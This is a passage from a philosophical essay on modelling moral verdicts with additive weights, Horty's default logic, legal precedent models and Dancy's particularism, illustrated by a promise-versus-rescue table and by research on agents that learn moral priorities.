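A defender of weights can reply that the list contains the wrong factors. Keeling's example is a bomb controlled by two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, that goes off if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are up, and two villains who don't know about each other each plan to flip a different one. People ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, and that condition is an exclusive-or. But the basic reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, not that a villain got past the guards. A single weight on whether the bomb will go off gives the right answer every time.

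The promise example allows the same reply. Danger to a third person is neither a merit nor a fault of the agent's act. What counts is what the act does about it, so the defender replaces E with two factors:

- L: the act leaves someone in danger (E and not B)
- S: the act saves someone from danger (E and B)

A weighted sum reproduces the whole table if the weights are −1 for B, −2 for L, +2 for S and +1 for R, and any sum below zero counts as "wrong".

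| Case | Factors present | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | not wrong |
| 2 | R | +1 | not wrong |
| 3 | L | −2 | wrong |
| 4 | L, R | −2 + 1 = −1 | wrong |
| 5 | B | −1 | wrong |
| 6 | B, R | −1 + 1 = 0 | not wrong |
| 7 | B, S | −1 + 2 = +1 | not wrong |
| 8 | B, S, R | −1 + 2 + 1 = +2 | not wrong |

The verdicts are right, but the scores are less convincing. In case 3, the agent leaves someone in danger to keep a binding promise. In case 4, the promise no longer binds, so the agent has less of an excuse, yet case 4 scores better. Adjusting the weights can't fix this, because release from the promise must have a positive weight to raise the score from case 5 to case 6, and a fixed weight then raises the score in case 4 as well.

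The defender could change the factors again, replacing B and R with "breaks a binding promise", weighted −1, and "keeps a binding promise", weighted +1. The scores still give the right verdict in all eight cases, and case 4 now scores −2 while case 3 scores −1.

Each change moves a conjunction out of the formula and into a factor. L is short for "E and not B", and "breaks a binding promise" is short for "B and not R". Repeating this could leave a single factor, "the act is wrong", with a weight of −1, which would fit any table of verdicts without explaining the verdicts. Whether weights can express a set of verdicts therefore depends on what is allowed to count as a factor, so anyone who claims that a person or a machine weighs factors has to name the factors first.

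One reasonable restriction is that the factors should be logically independent, so that any combination of them can occur. Keeling includes this in his statement of the additive model. B, L, S and R are not independent, because L and S can never occur together and each determines whether B is present. Only eight of their 16 combinations are possible.

Cleverly chosen independent factors can still reproduce the table. Let X mean that exactly one of B and E holds, so that the agent either breaks the promise when nobody is in danger or keeps it when someone is. X, E and R can occur in any combination. If they have weights of −2, −1 and +1 respectively, and any score below −1 counts as "wrong", the scores match the table.

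Graham Oddie used the same device on a view of Kant's, which Brown discusses. On this view, happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Suppose a virtuous, happy person has a value of 6, a virtuous, unhappy one 4, a vicious, unhappy one 2 and a vicious, happy one 0. No fixed values for virtue and happiness add up to these numbers, because happiness adds 2 for a virtuous person and subtracts 2 for a vicious one. The numbers do add up if happiness is replaced by just deserts, which a person gets if they are happy and virtuous or unhappy and vicious. Virtue is then worth 4 and just deserts are worth 2.

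### The difference test

To test whether two factors interact, measure the difference that P makes when Q is present, and subtract from it the difference that P makes when Q is absent:

D = (score with both − score with Q alone) − (score with P alone − score with neither)

If the scores are sums of fixed weights, D is zero whatever the weights are. Suppose someone rates how wrong acts are and gives 0 to an act with neither fault, 3 to a lie, 4 to a theft and 7 to a theft combined with a lie. Then D = (7 − 4) − (3 − 0) = 0. If the combination gets a 9 instead, D is 2, which means the two faults together are rated worse than the sum of their separate scores.

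The test needs graded scores of this kind and gives misleading results when applied to yes-or-no verdicts. Under a plain "and" rule, for example, an act is wrong only if P and Q are both present. If "wrong" counts as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, P makes no difference without Q and a difference of 1 with it, so D is 1, which looks like an interaction. But weights can express this rule by giving each factor one point and setting the threshold for "wrong" at two points. The underlying scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2, for which D is zero, so the apparent interaction comes entirely from the threshold. When applied to verdicts, the test gives a nonzero D for ten of the 16 possible verdict functions for two factors, and weights with a threshold can express eight of those ten.

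Graded scores also have a problem, because the test assumes that one point means the same amount everywhere on the scale. If a scale stops at 10 and malice alone earns a 9, all the other factors together can add at most one point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Trammell made a similar complaint about Rachels's example of the two cousins. He argued that both men are so malicious that people may not intuitively notice any further difference between killing and letting die.

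Changing the scale can also create or remove an interaction. If a case scores 1 with neither factor, 2 with one, 3 with the other and 6 with both, D is 2. After taking logarithms, D is zero because 6 is 2 times 3. A reversal is stronger evidence of an interaction. If breaking a promise makes things worse in safe conditions but better in an emergency, the reversal remains under any rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order.

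### Kagan's additive fallacy

The argument from Rachels's cousins depends on the additive model, and Kagan attacked it for that reason in *The additive fallacy* (1988). He rejects the assumption that an act's status is "the net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*).

Kagan argues that a single pair of cases can't prove a general claim about killing and letting die. Rachels found a pair that differs only in this respect, and in which killing seems no worse. Someone else can find another such pair in which killing seems far worse. If one pair were enough to prove the general claim, the two pairs together would prove that killing both is and is not worse than letting die. Kagan also asks why the factors should combine by addition and not by multiplication or some other function.

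Self-defence shows what another function might look like. Suppose that a man is trying to kill Ann beside a deep pit. She could save herself by pushing him in, or, if he were about to step backwards into it, by saying nothing. Many people would think both equally defensible. If the man were a harmless passer-by, pushing him in would be much worse than failing to warn him. Some invented scores bring out the pattern:

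| | Ann pushes him | Ann says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless passer-by | −10 | −4 |
| Attacker | 0 | 0 |

With the passer-by, pushing scores 6 points lower than saying nothing, and with the attacker the two score the same, so D is 6 and no fixed weights produce these scores. If self-defence simply added 10 points, pushing the attacker would score 0 and saying nothing would score +6, so pushing would still be 6 points worse. Multiplication does better, because self-defence can multiply the badness of either act by zero. The zero is essential, since multiplying by a positive number is equivalent to adding a fixed weight on a logarithmic scale, but zero has no logarithm.

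A defender of weights can point out that scores of 0 and +6 are both above the threshold, so the additive model permits Ann to do either, and the verdicts alone don't refute the model. The objection also depends on the judgement that pushing an attacker is not even slightly worse than letting him fall, and people are less sure about that than about whether Ann may defend herself.

Even so, Kagan's point about inference is persuasive, because a contrast pair shows only what a factor does in that pair's setting. In the promise table, release changes the verdict in one pair out of four, and a tester who picked any of the other three would conclude that release never matters. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Malm (1992) and Purves (2011) among the method's defenders.

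### Brown on what additivity rules out

Brown thinks Kagan's target is a careless version of additivity, in which the value of "X and Y" is always the value of X plus the value of Y. This can't be right, because "X and X" is the same claim as X. The value of X would then be twice itself, which is possible only if it is zero, so everything would have a value of zero. Adding the values double counts whatever the two claims share. For example, "the person is virtuous" and "the person is happy" both imply "the person is virtuous or happy", so the value of that shared part is counted twice.

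Brown's corrected version adds only parts that do not overlap. In the example from Kant, the smallest such parts are the denials of the four possible cases. Brown's formula gives them these values:

- not both virtuous and happy: −2
- not both virtuous and unhappy: 0
- not both vicious and happy: 4
- not both vicious and unhappy: 2

The last three are true of a virtuous, happy person, so the sum is 0 + 4 + 2 = 6. The other sums are also correct, at 4, 2 and 0. Brown proves that suitable values for the parts exist whatever values we give the whole cases. Additivity in this sense is therefore compatible with Kant's view and with any other ranking of the cases. Brown suggests that Kagan should have called his fallacy the "Naive Additive Fallacy".

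The proof shows that the values of cases can be written as sums, but it gives little help in predicting verdicts. There are as many parts as cases, and we can find the parts' values only by working backwards from the values of the cases. Brown accepts this, since he is asking only whether the sums can match. He finds it very implausible that the values of such parts explain the value of the whole. A tester who hopes to learn a few weights and apply them to new stories needs that stronger claim about explanation.

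Oddie's version, which requires independent factors, rules out a graded "and", such as one where a virtuous, happy person has a value of 1 and the other three combinations of virtue and happiness have a value of 0. Two independent yes-or-no factors arrange the four cases in a square, and if the values are sums, the two diagonals must have the same total. Here one diagonal adds up to 1 and the other to 0, however the cases are arranged. A yes-or-no "and" is still possible, because it needs only a threshold on the sum. Brown considers the requirement of independence arbitrary. Five cases, for instance, could never satisfy it, because five is prime and the cases would not fill a grid.

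### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling argues that the additive model has trouble even with "and" and "or". In his version the threshold is zero, and an absent factor counts −1 instead of 0, so the lack of a reason for an act counts against it. If two factors each have a weight of 1, the score is 2 when both are present, 0 when only one is, and −2 when neither is. If a score of zero permits the act, one factor is enough, which gives "or". If the score has to be above zero, the act needs both factors, which gives "and". Unequal weights don't help, because the heavier factor then determines the result alone. A single model has to treat ties in one way, so it can express only one of the two.

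Some moral judgements seem to require several factors together, while others need only one of several. In one of Keeling's examples, a court asks a witness whether she saw the defendant plotting against the state. She ought to say yes only if the answer is both honest and just. It would be unjust if the state were illegitimate and the plot had a good cause. In another example, someone has promised Grandma to give money to the homeless and now meets a homeless person in need. Either the promise or kindness would be enough reason to give.

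An obvious remedy is to move the threshold. If each present factor scores one point and each absent factor scores zero, "or" needs one point and "and" needs two. Keeling objects that an adjustable threshold acts as an extra reason that nobody notices when deliberating. He also asks what would set it at one point for some cases and two for others. The answer can't be that some are "and" cases, because that describes the verdicts the score was supposed to produce.

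The defender's best answer is that the threshold represents unlisted reasons, such as the cost to someone who gives money away, or the fact that testimony may send a person to prison. Keeling limits his dilemma to cases in which such background reasons balance out. A defender can deny that they do in his examples, but she then has to say what those reasons are. The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants one scale for all of ethics, but it matters much less for a table about one kind of act, such as breaking promises, where a single threshold has to fit only eight cases.

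### Weights that depend on context

Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, still adds up the weights of reasons but lets those weights vary with context. He points out that physical weight varies too. A phone weighs less in space than on Earth, but in any one place it has a definite weight that adds to the weights of other things. On Tucker's view, a reason has a default weight in itself and an embedded weight in a particular situation, and only embedded weights are added up. Other facts can make a reason stronger or weaker, remove its weight altogether, as coercion may do to a promise, or give weight to something that normally has none.

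This suits the promise example. If release removes the weight of a broken promise, R needs no weight of its own. The scores for cases 3 and 4 are then equal, and the model can represent the difference between a promise that the promisee has cancelled (case 6) and one that a rescue outweighs (case 7). With fixed weights, release could only outweigh the broken promise, not remove its weight.

Tucker uses the same idea against apparent counterexamples to addition. Suppose that helping Bert alone and helping Ernie alone each have a weight of 10, but helping both has a weight of 18. Tucker proposes that each benefit weakens the other when both are available, so each weighs 9 and the weights still add up to 18.

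Other examples can be handled by listing the reasons more carefully. John Horty imagines someone for whom heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, though the two together are a weaker reason because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Tucker answers that the basic reason is how miserable the run would be, and heat and rain matter only because they affect that. He also warns against counting anything twice. "It would cause pain" and "it would cause severe pain" are both reasons not to shoot someone, but their weights overlap. Adding them would be like adding the weights of the top 60% and the bottom 60% of a phone without subtracting the middle 20%.

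Dalia Drai objected that a theory like this can escape any counterexample by inventing the right adjustment. Tucker replies that an adjustment has to work in the same way across many cases, so an invented one will give bad results in others. He illustrates how to choose between adjustments with the case of a man who may save his wife instead of two strangers. The marriage could be a separate reason with its own weight, or it could strengthen the reason that her welfare already gives him. Tucker prefers the second account because the man acts for her sake alone, and it would be comical if he reasoned that he was about to lose a wife and also a marriage.

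The reply is fair, but the theory needs limits on how context can set the weights. If context could set them freely in each of the eight promise cases, the sum would fit all 256 verdict functions and rule out nothing. The limits alone determine what the theory rules out, and Tucker leaves them to particular moral theories.

One could also keep each factor's contribution fixed and give up addition. Bert's benefit and Ernie's would each contribute 10 in every case, but the rule for combining them would give a total of 18. It is then hard to say what "contributes 10" means, since adding Ernie's benefit raises the total by only 8. In the additive model, a factor's contribution is the difference it makes to the score, so giving up addition means defining "contribution" some other way.

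Ross's prima facie duties might supply a factor whose contribution stays constant, since he held that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act. That works for case 7, but case 6 is harder. Once the promisee has released the agent, breaking the promise no longer seems to count against the act. The factor's contribution has therefore changed, unless the factor was "breaks a binding promise" from the start.

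## The case for reasons that can be defeated

Using a strict conjunction means foreseeing every exception when writing it and ruling each one out when applying it. In the formula for the promise example, the clause about broken promises is "B and not E and not R". To apply it, someone has to check that nobody is in danger and that the promisee has not released the agent. The clause has no exception for a promise made at gunpoint, so under it, a victim who breaks such a promise acts wrongly. Adding "and not G" would fix that, but every judgement about a broken promise would then need one more check, and the next exception would require another edit.

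Someone who has promised to meet a friend usually concludes that they ought to go without first running through a list of possible emergencies, and takes the conclusion back if an emergency comes up. Standard logic doesn't allow them to take it back, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when others are added. In default logic they can, because a default rule holds only until a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. The rule "if you promised, keep the promise" can therefore stay as it is while other rules deal with danger, release from the promise and coercion at gunpoint.

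### Default rules and priorities

The philosopher John Horty turned default logic into a theory of reasons, first in the paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and then in a book of the same title (2012). A default theory has three parts:

- a set of facts
- a set of default rules of the form "X → Y", where X is a reason for Y
- a priority ordering, which ranks some rules above others and may leave some pairs unranked

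The promise example starts with two rules. The promise rule is "you made a promise → keep it", and the rescue rule, which has priority, is "someone is in serious danger → help them". In an emergency, the facts are that the agent made a promise, that someone is in serious danger, and that the agent can't both keep the promise and help.

The theory then looks for a set of rules that the agent can consistently act on. Horty calls any selection of the rules a scenario. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, give a compact version of his tests. To test a scenario, take the facts together with the conclusions of the rules in it, and sort all the rules as follows:

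1. A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and conclusions.
2. A rule is conflicted if they imply that its conclusion is false.
3. A rule is defeated if some triggered rule has higher priority and, given the facts, a conclusion incompatible with its own.
4. A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. With two rules there are four scenarios to test:

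| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | promise, rescue | none | promise | rescue | no |
| promise rule | promise, rescue | rescue | promise | none | no |
| rescue rule | promise, rescue | promise | promise | rescue | yes |
| both rules | promise, rescue | promise, rescue | promise | none | no |

Only the rescue rule on its own passes, so the agent ought to help. If nobody is in danger, only the promise rule is triggered, and the agent ought to keep the promise.

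Without the priority, the promise rule alone and the rescue rule alone would each be a proper scenario. Horty develops two logics for such conflicts. In the first, the agent ought to keep the promise and also ought to help, although the agent cannot do both. In the second, the agent ought to do one or the other.

Priorities also behave differently from weights, because the test for defeat compares rules two at a time. If a minor rescue outranks each of two promises, it defeats both, however much they might weigh together. If the two promises together should win, someone has to add a rule whose premise is their conjunction and rank it above the rescue rule.

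### Outweighed or cancelled

Release removes the agent's reason to keep a promise but gives no reason to break it, so treating release in the same way as danger would be a mistake. Suppose we added the rule "the promisee has released you → break the promise" and ranked it above the promise rule. The agent would then have a duty to break any promise after being released from it, and keeping the promise anyway, as in case 2 of the promise table, would become wrong.

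Horty's theory therefore also has rules that take other rules out of consideration, which is called undercutting. The release rule becomes "the promisee has released you → disregard the promise rule". A rule that the agent must disregard cannot be triggered, so it neither binds nor defeats anything. With this third rule the theory gives the right verdict in all eight cases:

| Facts | Promise rule | Rescue rule | What the agent ought to do |
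|---|---|---|---|
| neither danger nor release | binding | not triggered | keep the promise |
| release only | cancelled | not triggered | either is allowed |
| danger only | triggered but defeated | binding | help |
| danger and release | cancelled | binding | help |

The distinction matters if the situation changes. If a lifeguard reaches the drowning person first, the agent no longer has to choose between helping and keeping the promise, so the promise rule binds again. If the friend has already released the agent from the promise, the lifeguard makes no difference. The table also explains why an agent who breaks a promise to save someone may owe the friend an apology, while an agent who was released from the promise does not.

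The formula already matches all eight cases, so a default theory produces no verdicts that conjunctions can't, but it is easier to extend. Covering a promise made at gunpoint takes one more cancelling rule, and the three existing rules stay the same. A default theory also records the defeated reasons, which the formula does not.

Cancellation can be combined with weights, as in Tucker's theory. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) describe someone who has promised their mother to eat a piece of cake, while a hungry niece looks on. The promise and the pleasure of eating the cake each have a weight of 2. The niece's hunger has a weight of 3 and her pleasure 2. She stole a toy earlier, which counts 3 against rewarding her, but her regret reduces that to 1. Eating the cake therefore scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4,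 so both are permissible. Then the mother releases her child from the promise. Its weight drops to zero, so eating the cake scores only 2 and giving it to the niece is required.

### Reasoning from past cases

A default theory needs priorities, and courts have long drawn them from past decisions. A court's decision seems to lay down a rule, but later courts often "distinguish" the case, declining to apply the rule because the new case differs in some important way. In *Do precedents create rules?*, Lamond (2005) argues that this practice is hard to explain if precedents are rules. He proposes that a precedent is a decision about how the reasons in one case balance, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct.

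Horty made this idea precise in two models of precedent, which *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) restates. A past case consists of the factors on each side, the outcome, and the reason for the outcome, which is a conjunction of factors on the winning side that the judge considered sufficient. The case ranks its reason above all the losing side's factors taken together. Adding factors to the winning side or removing them from the losing side preserves the ranking. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks two sets of factors each above the other, and a judge may decide a new case in any way that keeps the collection consistent.

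In the reason model, the judge may choose some of the factors that favour the winning side as the reason, whereas in the result model the reason always includes all of them.

To see how this works, take the question "may the agent break the promise?" Danger (E) and release (R) favour "yes". A new factor, V, favours "no": the promisee has relied on the promise, for example by turning down another offer of help. Suppose that a judge has already decided one case, {E, V}, and answered "yes" because of E. The decision ranks E above V. Three new cases now come up:

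- **{E, R, V} is settled.** The answer must be "yes". A judge who wanted to answer "no" could cite only V, which would rank V above E and R together, and so above E alone. That contradicts the earlier decision.
- **{R, V} is open.** The earlier decision compared V with danger, and nobody is in danger here. "Yes" would rank R above V and "no" would rank V above R, and neither ranking contradicts anything decided so far.
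- **{E, V, T} is open.** T is a new factor against breaking the promise: a third person has relied on it too. The judge may answer "yes", which ranks E above V and T together. The judge may also answer "no" because of T, or because of V and T together, since no past case has ranked E above either. But the judge may not answer "no" because of V alone.

A strict rule that danger always permits breaking a promise would have decided {E, V, T} in advance. Under the precedent, the judge can still consider whether the third person makes a difference.

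The two models agree on these examples because the earlier case had only one factor on the winning side. They disagree if the first case is {E, R, V}, decided "yes" because of E. In the reason model, the decision establishes that E alone outranks V, which settles {E, V}. In the result model, it establishes only that E and R together outrank V, so {E, V} stays open. The choice of reason can therefore affect later cases even when the outcome of the first is not in doubt. If the judge had answered "yes" because of R, the reason model would settle {R, V} instead.

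Precedents in this form do not distinguish cancelling a duty from outweighing it. They treat release as one more factor for "yes", so {R, V} stays open until someone ranks R against V. This may be right if the promisee's reliance creates a duty of its own, such as a duty to make up for the lost offer. But if release cancels the only duty there was, the case should be settled without a ranking.

Some legal philosophers think that common-law rules are protected reasons, which combine a reason to do something with a reason to disregard certain competing considerations. *Protected Reasons and Precedential Constraint* (Mullins, 2020) shows that a model of precedent using protected reasons is in an important sense equivalent to the one using priorities. We may therefore be unable to tell from decided cases whether the judges weighed the losing factors or disregarded them.

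### Precedents as classifiers

Liu and colleagues also show how to turn a collection of precedents into a classifier, here a verdict function with three possible outputs: one for each side, and a question mark for cases in which either decision would be consistent. It must meet two conditions:

1. It covers every combination of the factors.
2. If it gives a case to one side, it also gives that side every case with the same or more factors in its favour and the same or fewer against it.

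Each precedent translates into a requirement that the classifier give the original outcome to a case with all the losing side's factors but only those of the winning side's factors that belong to the reason. Liu and colleagues prove that a collection of precedents is consistent if and only if some classifier of this kind meets all these requirements. This covers the result model, which is the special case in which the reason contains every winning factor.

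With E, R, V and T there are 16 possible cases. The precedent {E, V} settles the four in which E is present and T is absent, and leaves the other twelve open, so it is equivalent to a strict rule that "E and not T" is enough for "yes". If someone later adds another factor against breaking promises, the rule gains another "not". A strict conjunction has to list these exceptions, but the judge in the first case didn't have to think of them, because any opposing factor absent from that case automatically becomes one.

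These classifiers can also represent some rules that fixed weights cannot, such as the earlier rule that an act is wrong if both factors in either of two pairs are present. This is possible because the second condition lets a factor's effect vary between cases, as long as adding the factor never hurts the side it favours.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) suggests that such logics could help to check machine-learning systems that predict court decisions. The same check would work on moral verdicts. If a system's verdicts are that the agent may break the promise in {E, V} but not in {E, R, V}, they are inconsistent, provided that release favours breaking the promise. The tester can detect this without knowing which verdict is correct.

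### Agents that learn priorities

A group centred on the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence has used Horty's default theories to design artificial agents that learn their rules and priorities from criticism. Baum and colleagues begin with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their agent delivers packages in a simple simulation where a narrow bridge connects two shores. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

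The agent needs two rules: wait if someone is on the bridge, and rescue anyone who is drowning. The rules conflict when a person on the bridge blocks the way to a person in the water. The design handles each moment as follows:

1. The agent identifies the morally relevant facts and checks which of its rules it cannot follow together.
2. It finds the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random.
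3. It rules out every move that does not fit the chosen scenario and pursues its delivery with the moves that remain.
4. If the agent violates an obligation, a "moral judge", either a person or another program, tells it what it should have done and why.
5. The agent adds this as a new rule if it does not have it yet, and ranks it above every rule in the scenario it acted on.

Suppose the agent has both rules but has not ranked them, and happens to wait while someone drowns. The judge replies that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. From then on the agent ranks rescue above waiting. The Andersons' programs also learn from judged cases, but here each correction includes the reason for it, so the agent does not have to infer which fact mattered.

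Baum and colleagues describe the algorithm but report no experiments. In a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a first prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. The thesis treats not pushing people as a constraint, which the program can enforce by blocking moves, and rescuing them as a task that a neural network has to learn. In the initial tests, the agent learned from feedback what it ought to do and acted accordingly. Dargasz also compared it with an agent that receives separate rewards for moral behaviour and for making deliveries, and considers the results promising. The thesis also discusses limits, including the neglect of consequences and their likelihood. Because the moral judge in these tests was a program with its own rules, the tests show that an agent can recover priorities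 that someone has already written down, in a world with very few morally relevant facts.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to other kinds of AI agent, including language models. In GRACE, a moral module works out which types of action are permissible, the original agent chooses how to act within those limits, and a guard blocks any action outside them. The paper's example is an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's express wishes, and ranks the patient's wishes above privacy.

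A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The moral module classifies the patient's location as private data, so the system does nothing. An adviser objects that the system should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable, so the module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above privacy. The patient then sends the same message with a plea not to intervene. The new rule now conflicts with the rule about respecting the patient's wishes, and the module has no ranking between them. It therefore permits both reporting and not intervening, and leaves the choice to the underlying AI, which may estimate how real the risk is but may also consider its own objectives.

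This gap is worrying because the design is meant to keep moral decisions out of that part of the system. Another correction could rank reporting above the patient's wishes, but that ranking would hold for every foreseeable harm, including minor ones that patients are entitled to risk. A good adviser would need to give narrower rules, with premises that join more factors with "and". Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. A full evaluation, including studies with human overseers, is still to come.

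### Where the priorities come from

Default logic works out what follows from a set of priorities, whatever those priorities are. Had the promise rule ranked above the rescue rule, the same steps would have led the agent to meet the friend and leave the stranger in danger. In Dargasz's example, an agent that ranks rescue above not pushing people may knock someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. Dargasz calls this "arguably" sound reasoning, which makes the action justifiable. Someone who thinks it wrong to endanger one person to rescue another would reject the ranking, and the logic could not settle the disagreement.

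Feedback can supply the priorities only if it is consistent. If one judge criticises the agent for waiting and another criticises it for not waiting in the same situation, the agent ends up ranking each rule above the other, which the theory does not allow. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work and plan to begin with a program whose feedback is always consistent.

Courts have the same problem, as Di Florio and colleagues illustrate with two invented cases about trade secrets. In both, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the product could be reverse-engineered. The first plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, but won. The second had disclosed nothing, and the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, yet this plaintiff lost despite having the stronger case. A third case that combined all these factors would have to be decided both ways.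 Di Florio and colleagues therefore add dates and ranks of courts to the classifier, so that a later decision by a higher court can prevail. Moral judgements have no agreed equivalent of a supreme court, so anyone who builds priorities from people's verdicts has to decide whose verdicts prevail when they conflict.

Alcaraz and colleagues propose to estimate the weights of reasons from cases with known verdicts. Their program starts with a set of guesses at the weights, keeps those that match the most verdicts, and combines and randomly alters them over 100 rounds. With 50 considerations and 200 training cases, it predicted the permissible actions in about 90% of 300 new cases. But the experimenters generated all these cases from weights they had chosen, and they told the program which facts were reasons for or against which actions. The result therefore shows that the method can find such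 weights when they exist, but not that human moral judgements have this structure.

### Factors that stay on one side

Horty's models of precedent also assume that each factor always favours the same side, but danger does not do this in the promise table. The example about precedents avoided this problem because it covered only whether the agent may break the promise, and danger always favours "yes" on that question. Whether the agent may keep the promise is a separate question with its own precedents, and danger favours "no" on it. Together the two answers reproduce the verdicts in the table.

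A factor can also support opposite answers to the same question in different cases. If the promise was to keep watch during a burglary, the burglar's reliance on it is a reason to break it, because breaking it may make the burglary fail. In a precedent that ranks danger above reliance, reliance is a reason to keep the promise, so the precedent misdescribes this case. One remedy is to split V into innocent reliance and criminal reliance, much as defenders of weights redefine their factors.

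Default theories don't need to split V. They can include one rule that makes reliance on a promise to commit a crime a reason to break it, and another that cancels the ordinary rule about reliance in such cases. Horty uses this flexibility to examine Dancy's argument that moral principles cannot hold if reasons change with context. In a default theory, fixed rules can make different features count as reasons in different cases.

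## The case against a fixed list of factors

A default theory can let one feature count for an act in some cases and against it in others, but someone still has to write the rules that tell these cases apart. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that anyone could finish writing them, and he thinks a good judge of moral cases can do without them. Philosophers call his position moral particularism. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, Dancy explains that the boldest form denies that there are any defensible moral principles. The version he considers strongest allows that there may be some but holds, against generalists, that moral thinking doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of them.

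### Holism about reasons

Dancy argues from holism about reasons, the view that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the other side. His first example concerns belief rather than ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The same appearance is now a reason to believe the thing is blue. It no longer supports "red" at all, so it isn't a reason for "red" that something else outweighs.

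The same fact can also be a reason for acting in one case and a reason against it in another. That an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if someone wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Dancy doesn't see why moral reasons should follow a different logic from other reasons, especially as nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones.

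This conflicts with Ross, who thought that having promised to do something always counts in favour of doing it. Dancy imagines someone who has promised not to keep their next three promises. When they make the next one, having promised to do something looks like a reason not to do it. He also doubts that kinder-sounding factors, such as considerateness, always count in favour of an act. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that doesn't make it any better.

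According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), holism is the claim that any consideration that is a reason could count differently in some other case, so a feature that happens to count the same way in every actual case is not a counterexample. Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* describes a more cautious view, "weak particularism", on which some descriptive considerations vary in this way while others always count on the same side. Cullity points out that defenders of this view can't appeal to holism about all reasons, since the view itself makes exceptions.

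### Enablers, disablers, intensifiers and attenuators

Dancy also distinguishes reasons from the features that affect them. If you promised to meet a friend, the promise is a reason to go. That nobody forced you to make it isn't a further reason to go, but if someone had, the promise would not have been a reason either. Dancy calls such a feature an enabling condition, or enabler. His book *Ethics without Principles* (2004) adds three more roles, which the promise example can illustrate:

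| Role | What the feature does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| reason | counts for or against an act | The agent promised to come. |
| enabler | allows another feature to be a reason | Nobody forced the agent to promise. |
| disabler | stops another feature from being a reason | The promisee has released the agent. |
| intensifier | makes a reason stronger | The promisee turned down other help because of the promise. |
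| attenuator | makes a reason weaker | The promisee has since found someone almost as useful. |

Tucker's variable weights and Horty's cancelling rules can represent some of these differences, but a disjunctive normal form can't. In the conjunction "B and not E and not R", danger and release have the same status, although danger outweighs the promise and release cancels it. Contrast pairs don't separate them either, because adding danger or release to case 5, the ordinary broken promise, changes the verdict to "not wrong". Lindner and Möllney's method lists "the promisee had not released the agent" among the reasons why case 5 is wrong, but Dancy would call this fact only an enabler.

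Critics have called the distinction unnecessary, since one could treat the whole combination of facts as the reason. They have a point if a system only has to give verdicts. The distinction matters more if the system also has to explain them, because treating every fact as part of the reason allows odd explanations, such as telling a friend "I came because you didn't force me to promise."

### A list that keeps growing

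Dancy considers a generalist who claims that having promised to do something is always a reason to do it. If the promised act is immoral, the promise may be no reason to do it, so the generalist expands the reason to "the agent promised, and the act is not immoral". A promise made under duress raises the same problem, so the generalist adds another condition. The reason is "growing all the time", Dancy writes, and there is no obvious point at which it has to stop growing.

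The promise table grows in the same way. Let C mean that what the agent promised to do is seriously immoral, such as keeping watch during a burglary, and let G mean that the agent made the promise at gunpoint. With five factors there are 32 cases instead of eight, and a plausible rule for them is:

wrong = (B and not E and not R and not C and not G) or (E and not B) or (C and not B)

The clause about broken promises has two new exceptions, and the last clause is needed because keeping an immoral promise is itself wrong. Under this rule, 13 of the 32 cases are morally wrong. The table is four times as long, but the formula has grown by only two "nots" and one short clause.

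Dancy accepts that people may eventually run out of counterexamples. He objects that the resulting list is an elaborate guarantee that one of the facts in it is a reason, and is not itself a reason. He asks why the promise should need such a guarantee before it can count. The question is a fair challenge to a philosopher who thinks that reasons must come from principles. It is less troubling for a programmer, who needs a condition that guarantees the right verdict, even if it contains more than the reason. However, the programmer may never be able to finish the list.

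### Which particularist claims threaten a rule?

Particularists make several claims that are easy to confuse, because the same examples can illustrate all of them:

- Interaction: one factor can change the effect of another.
- Incompleteness: no finite list of factors and rules covers every case.
- Shapelessness: the acts that share a moral verdict have nothing in common that one could describe without moral words.

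A short disjunctive normal form can represent judgements in which factors interact. In the promise table, breaking the promise counts against the act in case 5 but doesn't count at all in case 6, as holism allows. The original formula still classifies both cases correctly with only two conjunctions.

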